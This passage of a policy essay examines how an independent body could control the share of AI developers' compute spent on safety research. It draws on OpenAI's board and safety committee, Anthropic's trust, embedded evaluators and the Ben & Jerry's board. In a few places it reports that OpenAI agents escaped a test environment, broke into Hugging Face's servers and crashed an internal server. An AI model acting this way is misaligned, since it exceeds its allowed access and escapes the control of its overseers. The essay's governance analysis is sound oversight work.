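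For an AI developer, the goal might be to devote an average of 30% of compute to safety over crunch time, and the instruments would be decisions about which projects get chips and when. An authority with only instrument independence could not change the goal, but it could lower the share to 25% when safety researchers had run out of good experiments and raise it to 35% after an alarming test. Researchers and politicians would also know roughly what to expect from the authority without knowing much about its members.

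The developer would have to give up the power to change the goal for safety research at crunch time, or it would lower the goal. It would also have to give up the power to define safety research, since it could otherwise meet the goal by relabelling other work.

### Who decides that crunch time has begun

If the authority's mandate starts at crunch time, whoever declares crunch time can delay the mandate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of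 the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, which would be a fifth of an 18-month crunch time.

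The speed of research is hard to measure, so Anthropic may not have misled anyone. METR estimated that scores on one index of model ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

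OpenAI and Anthropic measure AI's contribution to their research differently, and there is no obvious way to convert one measure into the other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development work is led by its model Claude. The estimate was under 1% in February and 26% in August, and Claude supplies some of the ratings behind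 it.

A mandate that began only after someone had proved that research was going twice as fast would begin late, so it would be safer to start once an outsider's estimated range includes a doubling. Under that rule, an authority at Anthropic would already be at work, based on METR's figures. The developer would lose some capabilities research during a false alarm, but it could get those chips back when the alarm ended. It could also avoid needing a start date by raising the safety share on a schedule, as Cotra suggested.

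### From advice to control of the budget

The weakest power the authority could have is to give advice. An adviser can argue, publish or resign, but a developer that wants to devote only 10% of its research resources to safety can still do so if the adviser fails to persuade it.

A veto over releases is a much stronger power, but it doesn't shift compute to safety research. The developer can still let its own researchers use a blocked model, which may be the model's most valuable use during a critical period. The veto could even lower safety research's share of research compute if the developer gives capabilities research some of the chips it had set aside for serving customers.

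The authority could try to demand more safety research in return for approving a release. In the earlier example with c = 1, raising the safety share from 10% to 30% lowers the developer's payoff by 0.02, so the developer would agree if a delayed release would lower it by more. But the authority would then be threatening to block a model it believed to be safe. If it also approved models it had doubts about in return for compute, its veto would no longer protect people from unsafe models.

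A release veto may also come too late. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

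A veto over training runs would apply earlier, but OpenAI's figures show how easily a developer can get around one. On 7 August, after early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

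These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI classified the chips by model and not by purpose, so some of those that moved may have gone to safety research. Colleagues told the company's analysts that researchers were finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra. An authority that can stop a run but can't direct the chips afterwards will mostly change which capabilities research gets done.

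Of these powers, only direct control of the research budget would let the authority set the share that goes to safety. It could reserve a block of chips for safety researchers and bar everyone else from using them, even when some sit idle for a day. Enforcing such an allocation seems technically easy. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and its compute for reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error) fell sharply. The authority would want at least one engineer of its own with access to such controls, so that it doesn't depend on others to carry out its orders.

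The developer could still give safety researchers plenty of chips but only an old model. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the most advanced agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that withholding the newest model could hurt a safety team about as much as cutting 40% of its staff. The authority's order should therefore cover which models safety researchers can use, as well as how many chips they get.

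The authority would need a veto over training runs as well as control of the budget. With both powers, it could stop a dangerous run and reassign the chips to safety research.

The authority also needs its own budget for AI use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. An authority with ten analysts using AI at that rate would spend about $6 million in a year of 250 working days. This is tiny compared with what a large developer spends on compute, but it is a lot for a small organisation, and the bill may keep rising. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. An authority that relied on the developer for free access could suddenly lose most of its analytical capacity if the developer withdrew it.

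### What counts as safety research

An authority that controls the share of research devoted to safety needs a way to measure it, which is difficult because much research serves both safety and capabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restricted its training systems and tested new protections. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the GPU allocation for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. If these runs are counted as safety research, as they reasonably could be, safety received more than half of that allocation. But OpenAI also had to fix its training systems before it could continue making Astra more capable, so it would probably have run many of the same tests if it had cared only about capabilities.

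One solution is to report a range. Suppose that 6% of research compute goes to work that only a safety researcher would want, 14% goes to work that serves both aims, and 80% goes to capabilities research. The safety share is then between 6% and 20%. If the authority sets a goal for the lower figure, the developer gains nothing by relabelling joint work as safety research. But that goal would also give the developer a reason to neglect joint work, some of which may be the most useful safety research. Setting goals for both ends of the range would reduce that problem.

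The authority could check the labels without a huge amount of work by picking 400 chip-hours at random from the developer's logs and finding out what each one was for. If 10% of chip-hours truly belong under a given label, the sample would estimate that share to within about three percentage points 95% of the time. That wouldn't settle a dispute over one percentage point, but it would reveal that a developer had relabelled ten percentage points of its research. The authority would need to see the real job descriptions and choose the sample itself.

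OpenAI already has software that sorts its agents' work by stage of research, such as designing an experiment, writing the code or analysing the results, but not by whether the work is on safety or capabilities. Adding that distinction would be simple in principle, but it would be odd to rely on the developer's own AI system to make it.

AI labour makes the measurement harder. For example, a developer might use 80 of its 100 units of research compute to run experiments and the other 20 to run AI researchers. If it gives safety research half of the AI researchers but only 5% of the compute for experiments, safety gets 10 + 4 = 14 units, or 14% of the total. The developer could still truthfully announce that half of its AI researchers work on safety, even though those researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

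An hour of AI labour also produces much more successful work on some tasks than on others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Nobody has published such a comparison for safety and capabilities research. If the gap were as wide there and safety were the harder of the two, giving safety 30% of the agents' hours would yield only about 12% of their successful work. The authority should therefore track chips, AI labour and finished work separately, and set safety's share in chips, which are the easiest of the three to count.

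### Evaluators with access but no authority

Outside evaluators already do part of this job. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

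METR is comparable to a bank examiner in terms of information, but it can only publish what it finds, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

This makes redactions a more serious problem for an evaluator than for an authority. In its earlier assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to state its overall conclusions, disclose that the company had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic made the redactions to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, and it could easily apply to a detailed account of where a developer's compute goes. An evaluator that can't publish such an account has little other influence, whereas a safety authority could read it and change the safety share while keeping the details secret.

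OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. What followed in November was more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
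- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. This is close to instrument independence without goal independence.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
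- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

All four can be useful, but their announced subjects don't include how OpenAI divides its compute. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a particular problem during crunch time, when the most important models may be ones that no customer has used. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

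Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting separate commitments it made to the White House. The programme may be a first step, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

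In September, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and the principles it wanted them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be much less so for a finding that the company had cut safety research, because the delay could last until the next quarterly review.

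### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot by talking to employees, who may not know how freely they can talk. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

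The three denied this a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

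OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information the researchers shared.

Without that, outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule on handling information while doing something they believed was part of their job. A company with valuable secrets needs such rules, and sharing information with a safety organisation isn't always harmless.

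But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In their letter, the three warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but an employee who has watched this dispute and isn't sure what the rules allow has good reason to tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed.

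A safety authority's founding documents should list what any employee may tell it without asking permission, including how many chips a project uses, what the project is for and whether managers have told anyone to relabel it. The developer could still punish an employee who sent the same material to a rival or a newspaper, but it would need an outside arbitrator's agreement to dismiss anyone for what they told the authority. The authority should also collect the most important figures directly from the developer's computer logs, so that it doesn't have to rely on employees to come forward.

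## Boards and safety committees: OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's

A company could give the powers of a safety authority to some of its own directors. This would require fewer new legal arrangements than creating a separate body, because a board can already approve budgets and dismiss the chief executive. But investors usually choose the directors, which gives those directors little reason to put safety above profit.

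A few companies have tried to get around this with mission guardians, people or bodies with the power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' returns. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, looked for companies whose guardians choose their own successors and whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which tried it first.

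### The Ben & Jerry's board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. The consumer goods multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. Unilever appointed two of the 11 directors. The other nine chose their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

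Unilever ran the finances and daily operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand, and they could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

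The public break came over Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the occupied territory would stop when the licence ran out at the end of 2022. Israeli law doesn't let a company refuse customers because of where they are, so in practice Ben & Jerry's would have to leave Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors objected publicly.

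Several US states then sold their Unilever shares under laws against boycotting Israel. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), they sold almost $1 billion in shares, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

It is hard to say how much of that fall the directors caused. Unilever was worth about $150 billion and released disappointing results around the same time. Fried and Reiter cite an early fall of almost $10 billion, but the headline of their source, a news report, was about rising commodity prices. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Even so, the announcement led to lawsuits against Unilever in two countries and much hostile attention from politicians and investors.

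Zinger was one of those who sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his licence when it had less than 18 months left, but the settlement made him the owner of the business.

The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again. The settlement included promises of $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and regular purchases of Palestinian almonds. But in late 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years. Magnum applied the limit retroactively, which forced out the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. The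 former directors are challenging the changes in court.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more formal power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and fully controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary.

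On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes beforehand. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

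According to later reporting, the board did not know that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT until after the release, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Gioino reports that former directors repeated under oath in 2026 that Altman had misled them. They were testifying at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman and another founder of breaking a founding agreement. The jury ruled against Musk, but its verdict on that claim doesn't show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

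Over the weekend, investors and senior managers pressed the directors to take him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company fail. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a reasonable reading of the directors' legal duties, but it was unlikely to persuade employees, many of whom owned part of the company.

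On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive three days earlier.

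By then the directors had no good options. Altman would be developing AI either at Microsoft, with most of OpenAI's staff and no nonprofit above him, if they held out, or at OpenAI, under a nonprofit board with different members, if they gave in. On Wednesday they gave in, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay. Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, co-author of the 1993 study of central bank independence in 16 rich countries, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

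In Lohmann's terms, the staff had an override, and Microsoft's offer made it easy to use. The easier it is to override a guardian, the less the guardian can demand before somebody does so.

Employees might have hesitated to sign the letter calling for the directors to resign if the directors had shown them documented evidence that Altman misled the board. Instead, the directors accused a leader the employees knew and gave no details.

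### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Altman was one of the committee's first members, but he left that September, when it became an independent committee of the nonprofit's board. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency.

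In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have made the committee much less important. Its subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public benefit, and the nonprofit would keep a large shareholding but lose control. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they insisted that the nonprofit stay in control.

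The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and the sole right to appoint its directors. Investors' returns were no longer capped. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

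The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar statement from Delaware set out the terms. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own standards for release.

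On safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. On paper, this is stricter than Rogoff's proposal, since his ideal central banker still cares about output.

But the people who apply this rule also run the company. At first, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. Two of about ten directors would still be a small minority.

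Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

There is now a little evidence of how the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that at other times it had caused a delay by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes this testimony, found it encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used these powers.

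The committee has delayed releases, but there is no public record of it stopping one for good. OpenAI's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, that the committee shares its preferences, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

### Does the committee have a say over compute?

California's agreement doesn't mention compute or the research budget. The committee oversees safety "with respect to model development and deployment", so its authority begins before release. It could perhaps demand more safety research in return for approving a model, but that would work only while the company wanted to release one.

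The rule about considering only the mission could be much more powerful. If dividing compute between safety and capabilities counts as a "safety and security" issue, the company's directors would have to make that decision without considering profit. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A company could argue that the research budget is an ordinary business matter, even though few decisions would affect its models' safety more.

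Under a less obvious clause, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research and AI models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore try to set up its own safety research programme and ask the company for researchers, its newest models and the chips to run them on. The company might dispute the request for chips, which the agreement doesn't list. It could also cut its own safety research to offset the Foundation's programme, leaving the total unchanged.

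The Foundation doesn't appear to want such a programme. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation has no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The committee also seems understaffed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but this helps only if the directors themselves are well informed.

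The Hugging Face break-in suggests they may not. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later, and the break-in followed. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. The committee later began overseeing the investigation.

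In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has a clear record on safety and helped develop the standard method for training AI models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

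Rogoff thought the public could judge a central banker by their past statements and career. By that test, Christiano is the closest thing OpenAI has to a conservative central banker. But he is one member of a committee, and he doesn't mention controlling compute in his statement.

Finally, the committee's powers are less secure than they look. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the state's consent. OpenAI would break the agreement if it abolished the committee's power to halt releases, but it might not if it interpreted "safety and security" more narrowly.

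### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually complain that mission guardians do too little because the guardians need investors' money and employees' goodwill. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and nobody can reward them for success at a goal as vague as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They see less danger in an arrangement like Anthropic's, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians.

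Their argument fits Ben & Jerry's well. The directors had gone well beyond the causes that the 2000 agreement listed, such as sustainable farming, and they ended up with the opposite of what they wanted.

The case against OpenAI's 2023 board is weaker. Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. But some of those researchers might have left anyway. One of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team had been short of compute from the start, months before the crisis. The crisis alarmed investors, but by March 2026 they valued the company at $852 billion.

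OpenAI since its restructuring is a useful third case because investors still can't remove the Foundation's directors. The safety committee has delayed models at least twice without visibly harming investors. Fried and Reiter don't expect trouble soon, but they worry about later directors, since nobody in 2000 foresaw what the Ben & Jerry's board would do in 2021.

Three companies are very few to generalise from. Fried and Reiter also discuss the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, where self-appointed guardians have control without this kind of conflict. Those guardians need the company's profits to pay for a school or for medical research, so they want roughly what investors want. This suggests the trouble comes from conflicting goals at least as much as from job security. A safety authority can't avoid that conflict, because it would be useless if it always agreed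 with the developer.

An independent authority over research allocation could avoid some of the vagueness of OpenAI's mission. "Benefit humanity" can justify nearly anything, including destroying the company. A mandate to keep safety's share of research near 30% is much narrower, and outsiders can check whether the authority is following it. An authority with that mandate would have had no power to dismiss Altman.

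Fried and Reiter's remedy is also less simple than it sounds, because the guardians lost both fights even though their opponents had no formal right to remove them. Unilever could sell the Israeli part of Ben & Jerry's because the brand's directors controlled its mission but not the business. OpenAI's directors did control the business, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Both boards seem to have misjudged how far they could go, like the authority in the earlier example that demanded one point too much and lost everything.

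An explicit right of removal might have prevented this by making the limits of the guardians' power clear. If Unilever had been able to replace the directors in 2021 after a difficult vote, the directors might have settled for a milder protest, and Zinger might still have only a licence. But investors with that right could also use it at crunch time, when a safety authority would be costing them the most. The right would have to be hard enough to use that investors would accept a high safety share instead.

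The history of Ben & Jerry's also supports a more favourable view of guardians. The independent board lasted 25 years under a much larger owner. Even after its defeat over Israel, it stayed in office for more than three years, took Unilever to court twice and won a settlement. An AI safety authority that survived that long would outlast the 18-month crunch time in Gan's baseline. But it would also need to prevail in disputes with the developer, and the Ben & Jerry's directors were less successful at prevailing than at staying in office.

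### When staff can leave and the winner picks the successors

The two boards lost in similar ways. Each had a legal right to decide but needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it or go elsewhere. After each board lost, the side it was meant to restrain gained influence over who replaced its members.

Staff may have less power to do this at crunch time, because AI systems that do research can't resign and join Microsoft. A board that controlled the models and the chips could lose many of its human researchers and still direct a great deal of research. However, it would need engineers to keep everything running, and cloud companies own many of the chips. A cloud company that sided with the chief executive could do as much damage as the staff threatened to do in 2023, so its contract should oblige it to keep serving the developer if the authority and the chief executive are in dispute.

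A law requiring every large developer to have a safety committee on its board would also help, since employees who left because they disliked one committee would face another at any other large developer. It would also weaken another of Fried and Reiter's objections, that companies without guardians will take the opportunities the others turn down.

But having a committee guarantees very little. US law has required large banks to have a risk committee on their boards since the financial reforms of 2010, and Silicon Valley Bank had one when it collapsed in 2023. A law on AI would need to give the committee its own staff, access to the computer logs and control of the safety share, and specify who chooses the members.

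OpenAI's board formally chooses its own members, but according to Gioino, Altman selected the current board. The 2023 crisis ended with a new board acceptable to Altman, whom the old board had dismissed. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six had joined in July and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that the directors would put business first, and Christiano's appointment shows that the board can choose someone who is openly worried. But the board could later choose people who are less worried.

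Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, appealed to the committee anyway. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed the committee's members as people who "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Employees are more likely to risk such an appeal if they believe the members don't owe their seats to the managers they are complaining about.

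After the independent directors left Ben & Jerry's, Magnum reportedly planned to appoint the next chair itself and let that person choose the rest. A safety authority's founding documents should therefore name an outside body to fill its vacancies, even if every member leaves at once.

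## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. It has seats for five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock and receive no share of its profits. On paper, this arrangement is closer to Rogoff's independent central banker than anything at OpenAI, where most of the people applying the safety rules also run the company.

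When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Even in a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, directors therefore have little incentive to put the public ahead of profit. The trust was meant to supply that incentive, because directors who ignored the public could lose their seats. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others.

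### How the trust works

The trust holds one Class T share, which has no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic handed over this power in stages, promising in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which pays trustees only for their time.

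The trustees' one-year terms are short for this job. Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms, partly so that no president can outlast them all. In an 18-month crunch time, every trustee would come up for renewal at least once. The other trustees decide on renewal, which helps protect their independence, but the company's right to be consulted gives managers a chance to favour people they find easy to work with.

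The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Loops thinks the trust would do this through the directors it elects, after receiving notice, and not with a veto of its own.

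### From the trustees to the chips

The trust is three steps away from the compute budget. The trustees elect directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive and senior staff decide which projects get chips.

The trustees can't set the safety share themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share registration explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. None of the powers Anthropic describes for the trust concerns compute. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events rather than ordinary commercial decisions. Crunch time would be an extreme event, but it would consist largely of budget decisions that each look ordinary.

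A majority of directors could set the share of research compute that must go to safety, for example at 30%, and dismiss a chief executive who refused to comply. They could also leave the details to the board's safety and risk committee. The Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have put both on the board.

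Each step can weaken what the trustees want. Suppose they want a safety share of 30% at crunch time and the chief executive prefers 10%. If the directors settle halfway, they will ask for 20%. If the chief executive then delivers halfway between that request and his own preference, the share will be 15%, and the trustees will get only a quarter of the increase they wanted even though everybody was fairly cooperative.

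The trust has also not always had the board majority it is entitled to. In early October 2026, loops counted seven seats on the board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held two, and a director chosen by investors held one. The trust could fill the other four but had filled only three, because one of its directors had resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had wanted to raise the safety share that summer and the others had not, Amodei could have decided the matter.

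The trust could presumably have filled the seat whenever it wanted a majority. But finding a director who understands AI research and has no ties to a competitor takes months, and six months would be a third of crunch time.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the trust a more direct but only advisory role. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and another officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, and the capabilities report it was based on, with the board and the trust. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. The third version still dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, although the trustees may well have agreed with that change.

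The trust could still use the company's later risk reports as a warning that crunch time is near. The trustees would need the confidential version, since Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was less alarming than the private one. They would also need figures on how Anthropic allocates its chips. The six METR staff with access much like an employee's may be better placed than the trustees to get these figures.

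To influence the safety share without giving orders, a trustee could ask every board candidate what share they would support at crunch time and publish the answers. Choosing directors is the trust's main job, so this would be hard to dismiss as meddling in strategy. The published answers would also give researchers and politicians a better idea of what to expect than a biography does.

### Who the trustees are

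The first five trustees in 2023 were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation;
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity;
- Zach Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures US, which supports charitable projects;
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

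Only Shah remains. Christiano, the one whose career had been in AI alignment research, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

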